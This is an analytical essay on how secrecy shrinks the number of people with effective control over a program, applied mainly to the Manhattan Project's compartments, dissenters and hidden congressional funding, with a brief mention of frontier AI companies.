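# How secrecy reduces the number of people who control a program, from the Manhattan Project to frontier AI

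## How secrecy limits who can steer a program

A secret program is one whose managers hide its purpose, methods or existence from people who could otherwise find out. Governments run such programs to build weapons, spy on rivals and carry out operations abroad. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known American example. Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models, also hide parts of their work.

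Secrecy is usually meant to keep an adversary from learning something useful, but it also keeps that information from most of the legislature, nearly all of the public and often most of the people doing the work. People who do not know what a program does cannot question it, redirect it or stop it, so secrecy limits who can control the program, whether or not anyone intended that.

### Effective control

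A person has effective control over a program if they know what it does early enough to change it and have the authority or leverage to do so. Authority is a formal right to decide, such as to approve a budget or overrule a subordinate. Leverage is any other way of making the people with authority change course. For example, an irreplaceable specialist can threaten to resign.

Steering a program requires all of these parts. A legislator who votes for a budget line without knowing what it pays for has authority but not the knowledge to use it. A technician may understand the whole design but have no means of changing it, and a minister who hears about an operation the morning after can no longer influence it.

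*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) draws a related distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, "the effective control over decisions". In its model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing, and succeed with probabilities E and e respectively. An informed superior picks the project she likes best. An uninformed superior approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because some projects are so bad that choosing blindly would be worse, and because the subordinate's favorite usually benefits her too. So the subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e.

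Aghion and Tirole's model does not include secrecy rules, but rules that make it harder for the superior to learn would lower E, the probability that the superior is informed. In an invented example, if the subordinate is informed 90 percent of the time and the superior 60 percent, the subordinate decides in 36 percent of cases (0.4 × 0.9). If the superior's chance falls to 10 percent, the subordinate decides in 81 percent of cases, even though formal authority has not changed. Timing also matters. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors and outside members of a thesis jury usually have to approve what is in front of them if they waited for the documents before getting involved.

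### An engineer meets the rules

President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the general American rules for classified information. Classification is a government's formal marking of information as secret, which makes unauthorized disclosure punishable. An official may classify information at one of three levels: Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave".

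Imagine an engineer who joins a defense contractor to design a cooling unit for a Secret project. She needs a clearance, an official finding that she is trustworthy enough to see secrets up to a given level. The clearance alone does not open any files. Under the order she gets access only if

- an agency head or a delegate has found her eligible, which is the clearance;
- she has signed a nondisclosure agreement;
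- she has a need to know the information.

The standard nondisclosure agreement is Standard Form 312. Whoever briefs her should have a copy of the government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet*, which reprints the relevant laws and orders. Need-to-know is the rule that a cleared person sees only the secrets her task requires. She does not decide this herself, because Obama's order defines need-to-know as "a determination within the executive branch". Our engineer receives a heat load, a set of dimensions and a weight limit. Nobody tells her what the unit will cool, because she can design it without knowing.

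Two years later the unit keeps failing, and she cannot work out why without knowing more about the machine around it. That information is in a compartment, a body of information that even cleared people cannot see unless they are on its access list. Her manager asks for her to be added, the official who keeps the list agrees, and a security officer reads her in, which means formally admitting her, usually after she signs another secrecy agreement. She learns that the unit cools a laser, but not where the laser will go or what it is for, because that is in a different compartment. She also may not tell the colleague at the next desk why the specification has changed.

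The order does give her some rights. Officials may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. Anyone with authorized access who believes in good faith that a classification is wrong is "encouraged and expected" to challenge it, is protected from retribution, and can appeal to an interagency panel. But these rights concern whether the information should be secret, so they don't help her if she thinks the laser itself is a bad idea.

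### How people drop out of control

Outsiders' influence over a program depends heavily on whether they know it has a secret. In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the legal scholar David Pozen builds on a distinction by the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. Outsiders facing a shallow secret know that someone is withholding something, so they can demand it, sue for it or try to guess it. They can do none of this with a deep secret, because they do not know it exists. Pozen concludes that their capacity to advise, oversee or criticize is then "not simply inhibited but nullified". Obama's order can keep a secret deep by allowing an agency to refuse to confirm or deny that records exist, if their existence is itself classified.

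People inside a secret program know that there is a secret, but each knows only part of it, such as the cooling unit, the optics or the list of targets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, describes something similar in ordinary workplaces, where employees' acts can each be legitimate but together break a law, without some of the employees realizing it. Employees in an open workplace could at least compare notes, which cleared staff in different compartments are not allowed to do. Officials can also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new and sensitive.

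The few people who are briefed on the whole program cannot check what they are told. Suppose a legislator with no training in physics hears in a closed briefing that the laser will work by spring. The physicist who could tell her that this is implausible is not on the access list, and neither are the colleagues whose votes she would need to cut the funding. She has formal authority and knows about the program, perhaps early enough to act, but she can do very little with either. Pozen notes that as more people learn a secret, they can pool their expertise and fill in what they are missing; a person briefed alone cannot do this.

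Whoever controls the access list therefore has a lot of power. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister, known only to the agency's leaders and a few people in the White House. If several Justice Department lawyers, whose main job is to enforce the law, are also told, they will probably object and may take the objection to other officials. Without them, everyone who knows about the plot has much the same training and loyalties. Overseers need approval for access too. Under US Department of Defense rules in place around 2013, eligible auditors, lawyers and investigators with duties toward a special access program (one with access limits stricter than normal for its classification level) counted as having a need to know. They still received access only "when determined necessary by an access approval authority".

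Our engineer may understand enough to object, but she can go only to her manager, who is committed to the laser, and to the handful of others on the list. Pozen argues that if the secret were shallow, the engineer could make her case to many people without revealing the secret. With a deep secret, her only recourse may be to make it fully public, which would expose her to punishment. Pozen suspects that deep secrets may lead to leaks for this reason.

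Secrecy also deprives the people in charge of outside criticism, because people who have never heard of the laser cannot point out its flaws. Pozen expects bias and groupthink to flourish in a small group that nobody challenges.

### Secrecy toward outsiders, between insiders and toward superiors

Who gains control depends on whom the secrecy excludes. Keeping information from outsiders frees a program's leaders from oversight by legislators, courts and the press, but it doesn't necessarily change the balance of power between leaders and their staff. When insiders keep secrets from one another, the advantage goes to people with access to several compartments, since only they can put the parts together.

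Secrecy toward superiors shifts control to their subordinates. A team that hides failed tests from its director prevents the director from deciding how to respond. Aghion and Tirole argue that when the two sides want sufficiently different things, a subordinate may withhold information for fear that a well-informed superior will use it to overrule him. Secrecy therefore doesn't always concentrate power at the top. A president who has never heard of a program does not control it, whatever secrets the president is entitled to see. One program can involve all these kinds of secrecy at once, so the top official can have a strong position relative to the public but little control over the staff.

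### Measuring the depth of a secret

"Deep" and "shallow" are the ends of a scale. Pozen places a government secret on it by asking

- how many people know of it;
- what sorts of people know, for instance only intelligence officers, or lawyers and auditors as well;
- how much they know;
- when they know, and especially whether they learn before the policy is settled or afterwards.

Pozen calls a secret deep if a small group of similarly placed officials conceals its existence, so that outsiders cannot learn about, check or influence what the group does. A secret is shallow if ordinary citizens know that officials are withholding something relevant and can roughly estimate what it is. Whether a secret counts as deep also depends on how it is described. Everyone assumes that the armed forces are developing new weapons, but hardly anyone may have imagined a particular laser weapon. Pozen admits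 he has no general solution to this problem.

Any secrecy can protect plans from adversaries and let officials speak candidly. Deep secrecy also preserves surprise, because even a vague announcement of a covert operation prompts people to look for it. Pozen accepts these benefits but thinks the case for deep secrecy is much weaker than the case for secrecy in general. Candor does not require deep secrecy, as Supreme Court justices show by deliberating in private at conferences that everyone knows about. The argument that deep secrecy produces better results also assumes that the people keeping the secret are the right ones to judge which results are better.

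Pozen's measures mostly concern knowledge and timing, so counting the people who can steer a program also requires considering their authority and leverage. The table does this for a program with 10,000 workers, comparing the program run in secret with the same program run openly. All of its numbers are invented.

| | Run secretly | Run openly |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Workers who know the purpose | 500 | 10,000 |
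| Workers who see the whole | 40 | 300 |
| Workers with effective control | 8 | 12 |
| Outsiders with effective control | 4 | 60 |

In the secret version, one worker in 20 knows the purpose, one in 250 sees the whole program and one in 1,250 can change it. The four outsiders might be senior legislators who receive briefings. If they are briefed only after it is too late to change the program, their number in the last row falls to zero, even though the same number of people know the secret.

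### What secrecy adds to hierarchy

Hierarchy is the main rival explanation for narrow control in secret programs, and it is a strong one. Even the open version puts only 12 of its 10,000 workers in control, compared with 8 in the secret version, so most of the narrowing comes from hierarchy rather than secrecy.

In *Oligarchy*, an extract from a 1911 book on political parties, Robert Michels looked at socialist parties and trade unions whose members elected their officers and could in principle dismiss them. A few leaders still ended up running them. As the organizations grew, Michels wrote, the members' control became "purely fictitious" and members had to make do with "summary reports". Vaughan uses "structural secrecy" to mean the way an organization's ordinary structure hides what goes on inside it. Division of labor, hierarchy, distance and specialist language all keep people from knowing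 what others are doing. Rules meant to spread information can make this worse by producing more paper than anyone has time to read.

In the invented example, secrecy accounts for the loss of 4 insiders and 56 outsiders. It also removes a form of leverage not counted in the table. If all 10,000 people knew what they were building, they could refuse together to build it, but secrecy keeps 9,500 of them from knowing and so from refusing on those grounds. If secrecy has a large effect of its own, that effect seems more likely to be on outsiders and ordinary workers than on the number of bosses.

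The effect of secrecy is hard to isolate in real cases because no organization is perfectly open. Jana Costas and Christopher Grey write in *Secrecy at Work* that secrecy is "endemic within work organizations"; companies hide things from competitors, and staff trade confidential gossip. Cause and effect can also run the other way, since a group may be able to keep a secret because it was small to begin with. Alexander Hamilton, arguing for a single chief executive in *Federalist 70* (1788), wrote that "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" come more readily to one man than to any greater number.

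It would still point to secrecy if someone with authority over the program asked about it and was refused because they were not allowed access. An overloaded boss, by contrast, could have found out by reading the report. It would also point to secrecy if more people gained control after the secret came out, even though formal powers had not changed. But if people entitled to know never asked, or knew in time and still could not change anything, hierarchy or indifference may be enough to explain why so few people had control.

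Any such comparison is incomplete because researchers can study a deep secret only after it has come out. As Pozen points out, they can never be sure how it compares with the ones that remain unknown.

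## Compartments in the Manhattan Project, 1942–1945

The United States kept the Manhattan Project secret until it bombed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. Enough has since become public to say roughly who knew the project's purpose, who directed it and what happened when someone inside objected.

The US Army took over American atomic research from a civilian agency in 1942 and put Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, in charge that September. His organization, the Manhattan District, built plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to separate uranium-235, the form of uranium suited to a bomb. It also built reactors at Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium, the other bomb material, and a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, to design the weapons. University laboratories in Chicago, Berkeley and New York did related research.

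The government's research committee already had a policy of strict compartmentalization in 1940, before Groves took charge of the project, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's official history, *Security and the Manhattan Project*. Under civilian control, the policy applied mainly to research. The Army extended it to almost everything the project did.

### Groves's rules

District regulations imposed a strict need-to-know rule. Employees were supposed to work in small teams that could not inspect or discuss other teams' work. Nobody was to have access "solely by virtue of his commission or official position".

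The main sites were far apart, surrounded by fences and military police, and nobody could travel between them without Groves's permission. Inside, workers' badges showed how much they could know. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) describes red and blue badges for construction workers, junior engineers and metallurgical workers, who learned only what their tasks required. Senior scientists and engineers wore white badges. They generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb, and at Los Alamos the badge let them attend the director's lectures on the project's progress.

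The District also tried to prevent outsiders from working out the purpose from its paperwork and purchases:

- It broke up plant blueprints so that each recipient saw as little as possible of the overall design.
- It told manufacturers not to make and assemble an item in the same place.
- It had plant managers divide orders for raw materials among several suppliers.
- It used code names. Los Alamos was Site Y, plutonium was 94, and the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, was A. H. Comas.

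At Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant, which separated uranium with huge magnets, officials gave workers a plausible but false explanation of the process and the product.

In June 1943, Groves, Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, agreed on rules for sharing information between the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories. The laboratories could exchange only information that would help the work at both. The agreement listed what they could share and excluded material about production reactors, weapons and schedules. It also named who could share information and limited them to formal reports, secret letters and visits. The most sensitive matters could be discussed only when Oppenheimer or a designated group leader visited Chicago. The stated aim was still "to maintain as rapid and effective interchange of information as possible".

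Groves also had his own security staff. Ordinary engineer districts handled local security themselves and turned to Army intelligence for larger problems. For the bomb project, Major John Lansdale asked each of the Army's regional commands to choose an officer who would report directly to him, bypassing the command's intelligence chief and its commanding general. Lansdale also ran a partly clandestine group inside the Army intelligence office at the Pentagon. It was officially called the Investigation Review Branch, but in practice it answered to Groves. When the War Department reorganized its counterintelligence work at the start of 1944, Groves moved Lansdale's unit into his own organization. The District eventually had eleven branch intelligence offices, and its agents posed as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers.

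Groves, who decided what everyone on the project could know, could also overrule these people and make exceptions to the usual clearance standards. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer, Boris Pash, reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party, and listed replacing him as one option. Groves ordered that Oppenheimer receive his clearance "irrespective of the information which you have concerning Mr. Oppenheimer". He later wrote that no agency responsible only for military security would have cleared Oppenheimer.

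### How many people knew

Published figures for the project's workforce range from about 125,000 to more than 600,000, mostly because they count different things. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses a once-secret personnel report, which shows that contractor employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Statista gives almost 130,000 for the same month. The difference may be due to rounding or to the inclusion of soldiers and government staff.

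The larger figures count everyone hired over the life of the project. Turnover was very high, averaging 20 percent a month among construction workers at Hanford. Contractors had made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 of these came before the war ended, assuming that contractors replaced about 17 percent of the workforce every month. The number of people would be lower if some were hired more than once.

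Most Manhattan Project workers did not know what they were making. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* says that only project officials and top scientists knew. Many workers found out from the radio after Hiroshima, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. On the day of the bombing, Patterson (1945) wrote to Oak Ridge workers that none of them "knows the whole story" (*US Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson's Letter to Employees*).

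There seems to be no official count of the people who knew the project's purpose. Los Alamos, where knowledge was most widespread, had a couple of thousand contractor employees at most, and many of them lacked white badges. Senior scientists elsewhere also knew, as did some engineers at the main contractors, Army officers, officials in Washington and the British scientists on the project. A reasonable guess is that between 1,000 and 3,000 people knew at any one time late in the war. In August 1945, *Life* magazine guessed that a few dozen people had understood the project's full meaning and that perhaps a thousand others had known it involved atoms.

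Perhaps 10 to 40 people understood the project as a whole, in the sense that they knew what each main site was for, how far along it was and how the parts would come together. The museum describes Groves as the only person knowledgeable about the entire project, which is true only by a stricter standard, and perhaps not even then. His deputy Kenneth Nichols ran Oak Ridge but had no part in planning the bomb's use. Groves himself said he was "familiar" with the barrier, the fine filter on which one of the Oak Ridge plants depended, but did not know it in detail.

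| | Approximate number | As a share of peak contractor employment |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor employees, June 1944 | 125,000 | 100% |
| People who knew the purpose | 1,000–3,000 | about 1–2% |
| People who saw the whole | 10–40 | less than 0.05% |

The last two rows are rough estimates, and they include some officials and soldiers who did not work for contractors.

Few employees of any company this size would have seen the whole operation, so hierarchy can explain much of the last row. But it cannot explain why nearly everyone didn't know the purpose, since people who build an ordinary munitions plant usually know that it will make munitions.

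This ignorance limited how workers could use their leverage. Among construction workers at Hanford, resignations outnumbered dismissals three to one. Wellerstein gives the recorded reasons: illness (26 percent), moving away (19), another job (14), working conditions (13), illness in the family (13), living conditions (7), military service (6) and wages (2). None of these reasons, which total 100 percent, concerns what the plant was for. Workers who didn't know about the bomb could not quit over it, though given the war, many would probably have stayed if they had known.

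### Who directed the project

Very few people had formal authority over the project as a whole:

- **The Top Policy Group** consisted of President Franklin Roosevelt, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the Army chief of staff George Marshall, and two science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant.
- **The Military Policy Committee** supervised Groves. Its members were Bush, with Conant as his alternate, General Wilhelm Styer of the Army and Admiral William Purnell of the Navy.
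- **Groves** ran the project from a small office in Washington.

In a 1960s interview with the journalist Stephane Groueff, published by the oral-history site Voices of the Manhattan Project, Groves described how little his superiors asked about the project. He did not know whether Roosevelt had ever asked about it, and had seen him only once. Bush spoke to Roosevelt about it from time to time. Groves had no dealings with Stimson until the fall of 1944, but by April 1945 they were meeting constantly.

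Marshall received one report in December 1942 and the next in August 1943. Groves wrote the second in a hurry because he had just heard that Roosevelt and Churchill were about to meet in Quebec, where they would discuss atomic cooperation. Nichols delivered it by hand. Marshall had it put in a safe and said he was afraid it had come too late. Groves thought perhaps two more written reports followed.

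Groves told Groueff that in Marshall's place he would have demanded reports. He called the failure to demand them a mistake, but "very convenient from my standpoint". He seems to have meant Marshall's failure, although the conversation had also touched on Roosevelt. The barrier was not working at the time, and Groves saw no reason to report this.

The Military Policy Committee met more often, but its role shrank. Groves kept the minutes, which at first recorded the committee's decisions. Later minutes included an item headed "General Groves reported the following decisions", which grew until, in the last few meetings, the committee made almost no decisions of its own. It had become much like the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model.

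Groves is not an impartial witness. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, calls his recollections in another interview from the 1960s "self-justifying to a fault", and a story about being left alone and succeeding makes him look good. The official history also mentions periodic briefings he prepared for the committee and the Top Policy Group. Still, he seems unlikely to have invented the general pattern, since his account also makes his superiors' supervision look poor.

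Marshall and Stimson were entitled to ask about the project but mostly did not, so delegation explains Groves's freedom from his superiors better than compartments do. Secrecy mattered more in keeping other people from asking. Congress funded the project although most of its members did not know about it, and Harry Truman got his first full briefing only after he became president. Atomic Archive counts this as an advantage, because Groves could make decisions "with little regard for normal peacetime political considerations" as long as the White House supported him.

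### Los Alamos and the cost of not knowing

Scientists were used to discussing their results freely, and many objected to the rules. Oppenheimer insisted that Los Alamos needed weekly colloquia where scientists from different groups could hear about one another's problems. He got them, but only on site and only for senior staff. This exception shows that he had leverage as well as authority, because Groves considered him essential.

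Other scientists could complain but not change much. Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse, decided after a month at Los Alamos that he would be more useful back at the company. He wrote that the policy was like doing a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back". In December 1942 Compton proposed exempting more senior people from the compartments. In June 1943 Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, worried that the rules for Chicago and Los Alamos were too strict.

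The strongest claim that compartments slowed the project came from Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist at Chicago who had been involved since the beginning. After the war, he told a congressional committee that the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. He said scientists had failed to realize that they could produce enough uranium-235 "because the two two's were in a different compartment". His claim is hard to test. Szilard had resented Groves for years, and engineering trouble such as the barrier would have caused delays under any rules. He also argued that compartments did not work well because important matters gradually leaked through them. If so, some of the missing knowledge should have reached the people who needed it, though perhaps too slowly to help.

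Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, gave two more specific examples in his 1975 lecture *Los Alamos from Below*. In the first, his colleague Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge and saw workers moving a large container of uranium solution. They planned to handle purified uranium the same way. Army officers knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed and thought the plant would never hold that much in one place. They did not know that a far smaller amount could start a chain reaction in water, which slows neutrons and makes them more likely to split uranium. The reaction could have given people nearby a lethal dose of radiation, though it would not have exploded like a bomb.

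Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain the danger. If the Army refused to let him tell the plant's staff, he was to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety. By Feynman's account, an officer thought about it for a few minutes and agreed to let him tell them, and the engineers then changed their designs.

Secrecy was probably not the only cause. The project was so rushed that it skipped pilot plants, and Oak Ridge had few specialists in this kind of physics. But because of the secrecy rules, the people handling the uranium could not recognize the danger, and Feynman needed permission to describe it.

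Feynman's second example comes from inside Los Alamos, where young soldiers with technical training ran calculations on IBM punched-card machines. Nobody had told them what the numbers were for. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, and Feynman said they then began working at night without supervision and inventing better methods. The group finished nine problems in three months, compared with three in nine months before they were told.

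If those figures are right, output rose ninefold, from one problem every three months to three problems a month. Learning the purpose probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Feynman had just replaced a leader who had become distracted by the machines, and the operators had had months of practice. They also started running several problems at once, using cards of different colors, so a single problem still took much longer than the group's output suggested. Perhaps the operators would not have thought of these improvements without knowing why the work mattered, but there was no similar group that stayed ignorant to compare them with, and the only account is Feynman's, from thirty years later.

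### Dissent inside the compartments

The few people who knew about the bomb could object to their superiors, and some did.

Before his first visit to Chicago, Groves was told that Szilard would resent him. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, recorded in 1965, Groves said Szilard had wanted a committee of scientists to replace Bush and Conant and had expected to dominate it. Groves kept Szilard under surveillance, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records.

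Gest recalled in *Memoir by a signer in Oak Ridge* that scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge held meetings in the last months of the war about the political consequences of atomic energy. In July 1945 Szilard circulated a petition to the president about the bomb's use, and one surviving copy has about 68 signatures. Truman never saw the petition. A critical report from a committee at Chicago reached Stimson's office, with a covering note in which Compton expressed doubts about it. So compartments did not stop informed scientists from organizing within their own laboratories, but those scientists could take their arguments only to officials already committed to the project.

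Oswald C. Brewster got further than Szilard. He was an engineer in New York who worked on separating uranium for the Kellex Corporation, a contractor. Mitchell's *The Amazing Saga of Manhattan Project Engineer Who Tried to Halt* describes the letter of about 3,000 words that Brewster wrote on May 24, 1945, after Germany's defeat. He sent it through Army channels to Truman, Stimson and James Byrnes, who soon became secretary of state. Brewster had supported building the bomb as long as Germany might get one first. Now he opposed using it on Japan and warned that other countries would race to build their own.

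Brewster also objected to how few people were advising President Truman. He argued that they were all closely tied to the project and had personal or career reasons to want the bomb used. He asked Truman to seek "disinterested counsel." Pozen makes a similar criticism of deep secrets.

Stimson called the letter a "remarkable document", urged Marshall to read it and then gave it to Truman. There is no sign that Truman read it or discussed it with anyone. The minutes of a high-level meeting on the bomb a week after Brewster wrote do not seem to record Stimson or Marshall mentioning it. Brewster was never arrested, although he later said that agents had followed him and tapped his phone.

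Brewster knew early enough for it to matter, and his letter reached people with the authority to act, but he had no leverage over them. An engineer at an openly run project could have tried to gain some by persuading colleagues, members of Congress or newspapers, but Brewster risked prison if he did so.

*The untold story of the only A-bomb whistleblower OC Brewster*, by Mitchell, raises the question of how many more people might have spoken up if they had known what they were building. There is no way to tell, but it may not have been many. Mitchell notes that the scientists who did know were proud of the work and determined to defeat Germany and Japan. Eugene Rabinowitch, a scientist at Chicago, seriously considered telling the public but decided against it. After Japan surrendered, the Manhattan District wrote to Szilard that the end of the fighting had not changed the limits on what he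 could release.

### Groves's defense, and what got through

Groves considered compartments "the very heart of security". He wanted to keep the project secret from Germany and Japan, which might have sped up their own work, spied on the plants or sabotaged them. He also thought the rules "greatly improved overall efficiency" by keeping people on their own tasks and away from problems that merely interested them. Goldberg (1995) writes in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves saw the scientists' contribution as crucial but only one of many components.

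Some critics later accepted part of the case for secrecy. James Franck, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist who chaired the Chicago committee, said in September 1945 that the Army officers had been unrelenting about secrecy and "had to be". He added that the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time. The case for compartmentalization looks weaker on efficiency than on security. The project built a bomb in under three years, but nobody knows how long it would have taken with looser rules, and Los Alamos got an exception because its scientists needed to talk to each other. British scientists also complained that the Americans used compartmentalization as an excuse to withhold information from an ally.

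The system appears to have succeeded against Germany and Japan. The District found no Axis espionage against the project and no confirmed enemy sabotage. The press also helped, after the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters in June 1943 not to mention atomic energy, uranium and a list of related subjects. District staff eventually checked about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines.

A few stories appeared anyway. In late 1943 a *Washington Post* columnist reported that a Senate committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington state. Tennessee newspapers quoted a general who had mentioned secret work near Oak Ridge on "a weapon that possibly might be the one to end the war". Censors got both stories withdrawn before they spread far. For people living near the plants the secret was shallow, because they could see that the government was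 hiding something very large, even if they couldn't tell what it was.

Soviet intelligence did much better. Its sources were passing on information from the Berkeley laboratory as early as 1942 or 1943, and from Chicago by 1944. The National Counterintelligence Center judges that the most useful espionage took place at Los Alamos in late 1944 and early 1945. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant there, helped pass secrets to Soviet agents, as did Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist on the British team.

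These cases support Groves's worry about openness, since the laboratory with the freest discussion was also the most valuable to spies. But Berkeley and Chicago leaked too, and stricter compartments could not have kept Fuchs from the parts of the design he was there to work on. Soviet officials were learning about the bomb while almost no one in Congress knew about it. American counterintelligence discovered the spying at Los Alamos only in the late summer of 1945, and Fuchs remained free until the British arrested him in 1950.

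## How Congress paid for a bomb it did not know about, 1942–1945

Groves could keep workers ignorant of the bomb by compartmentalizing their work, but he also needed money, and the US government may spend only what Congress has appropriated. By the end of 1946 the Manhattan Project had spent $2.191 billion. During the war, the administration told seven of the 531 members of Congress what the money was for.

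### Where the money came from

In October 1941 Roosevelt indicated at a White House meeting that he would find the money for a bomb, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018). According to Atomic Archive, he approved full-scale plants in December 1942 based on a report that itemized $500 million. That was about a quarter of the eventual cost.

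At first the project didn't ask Congress for anything. *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry, 2010) quotes Groves's 1962 explanation that plans were changing too fast for a regular budget, so the War Department funded the project as needed from money it already had. Congress had voted that money for broad purposes such as the work of the Army Corps of Engineers, and no committee had received a request for a secret weapon.

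Groves needed new money for fiscal years 1945 and 1946, and the War Department hid his requests inside other requests. Most of the project's funds before July 1945 came through two budget lines. "Engineer Service, Army" paid for the Corps of Engineers, and "Expediting Production" was nominally for speeding up munitions production.

Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, a 2024 interview with the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson, puts the project's share of the 1944 military spending bill at $800 million, about a third of its total funding. Edmondson read the floor debates in both houses and found that nobody asked about the money. One senator objected to a provision that he thought had nothing to do with military spending. The published hearings covered the training of cadets and the ratio of officers to maintenance staff, but not "Expediting Production".

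Edmondson, who reads spending bills for a living, said she would not have noticed the item either. Congress often uses vague labels for ordinary programs, which can explain some of this silence without a conspiracy. But a few leaders had also agreed to discourage questions.

### The briefings of 1944

Stimson and his colleagues held separate meetings for the two houses:

- **House:** Speaker Sam Rayburn, majority leader John McCormack and minority leader Joseph Martin.
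- **Senate:** majority leader Alben Barkley, minority leader Wallace White, and the two senior members of the subcommittee on military appropriations, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges.

Statecraft's introduction to the interview gives the number of informed legislators as eight, but a list Groves drew up in April 1945 has only these seven.

According to Groves, Stimson told the House meeting about the project's spending, future needs, construction program and rough schedule. Marshall explained how the bomb fitted into the war plans, and Bush described the science and what the weapon might do. Pry says all three men also briefed the senators. But Edmondson found that Stimson wrote in his diary that he was disappointed Marshall could not come to the Senate meeting, and the diary is probably the better evidence.

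The officials wanted money, secrecy and help in preventing debate. The House leaders approved "without reservation" and said the Appropriations Committee would need no further explanation. Rayburn would learn in advance where the requests would appear in the bill and tell McCormack and Martin. The three would then tell a few committee members that they had discussed the requests with Stimson and Marshall and that nobody should question the items. Everyone else would hear only the most general reasons.

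Officials and Groves gave different reasons for telling anyone in Congress. Edmondson said that some administration officials described the meetings very deferentially, as a way of including an equal branch of government. She thought their private attitude was more that they needed the money and supposed they had to tell somebody. Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, wrote that Roosevelt had approved the briefings "in order to maintain security during consideration by Congress" of the appropriations, which suggests that the administration told seven members to keep the other 524 from asking questions.

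Both the timing and the choice of people support Groves. The briefings came when the existing money was no longer enough, more than a year after Roosevelt had approved the plants. The House group included the three men best placed to stop a debate, and nobody was chosen because he sat on the committee that examined the spending. Still, the officials did tell leaders of both parties what the weapon was. A story that Senator Millard Tydings told in 1947 suggests they might have got the money without doing so. He remembered Marshall asking the Appropriations Committee for a billion dollars and requesting that nobody ask what it was for, and he said the committee responded by asking "whether a billion dollars would be enough".

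### What other members heard

Tydings told this anecdote two years after the war and gave only the gist of what Marshall had said, so a document from the time is more reliable. The War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), which Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson wrote to Stimson on February 25, 1945, describes the department's dealings with Congress.

Patterson wrote that officials seeking new money had mentioned the project "in a general way" to the House subcommittee on military appropriations and told its members that it was the reason for the large sums under the two budget lines. He and Marshall had testified about it in closed, off-the-record sessions, which would explain why Edmondson found nothing in the published hearings. So the leaders' promise of no further explanations did not hold for long.

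In early February 1945 Patterson asked another House subcommittee, which handled requests for extra money during the year, to let him move other War Department funds into "Expediting Production". He said the money was for a most secret project that the president had ordered and that was very important to winning the war. He disclosed that the project had already cost $1.2 billion but declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee showed no sign of opposing the transfer.

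So some appropriators knew that the project existed and roughly what it cost, but not what it was making. Other members had heard about it from constituents, and rumors circulated of waste and expensive housing. The project was hard to hide because it employed so many people and was having such trouble recruiting more. Patterson reported "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress at being unable to find out anything officially. In Pozen's terms, the project was a shallow secret to these members, and some of them demanded to know more.

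Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the military appropriations subcommittee, pressed hardest. He paid for his own trips to military sites to look for waste, and became suspicious of Oak Ridge because the Army would not let him in. In 1944 Patterson persuaded him to put off a visit. By February 1945 Engel was angry again, and on February 24 Patterson and Groves met with him and Representatives John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth in Taber's office.

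Patterson, the official asking Congress for the money, told them that he did not know the nature of the project himself. He pointed to the quality of the scientists and companies involved and asked them not to discuss the project publicly. Engel replied that he had a duty to find out why the War Department was spending public money, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

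Taber and Wigglesworth suggested showing Engel a rough breakdown of what the department had spent on land, roads, housing and factories. Patterson agreed, partly because the House was due to debate the subcommittee's report that Wednesday. He also proposed that congressional leaders choose two senators and two representatives, all of "outstanding discretion and reliability", to tour the two main plants. Edmondson writes that Roosevelt approved a visit to Oak Ridge by Engel and several others, and that Truman had to approve it again after Roosevelt died. She found no record of what Engel thought of Oak Ridge. Groves wrote that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether it needed more money, but Edmondson advises caution about his stories.

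Engel got further than any other uninformed member because he could threaten a public debate, and the program's secrecy made that threat more powerful. But he wanted to find waste, and the department could satisfy him with figures for roads and housing. He did not know about the bomb, so he could not use his leverage to question it.

Two months after the meeting in Taber's office, Groves wrote in his memorandum for the new president that members of Congress who received inquiries from citizens had been "most cooperative" in accepting that security prevented an answer. He may have meant only inquiries that began with constituents, but he left out Engel's threat of an investigation, which he had heard in person.

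### What the seven could have changed

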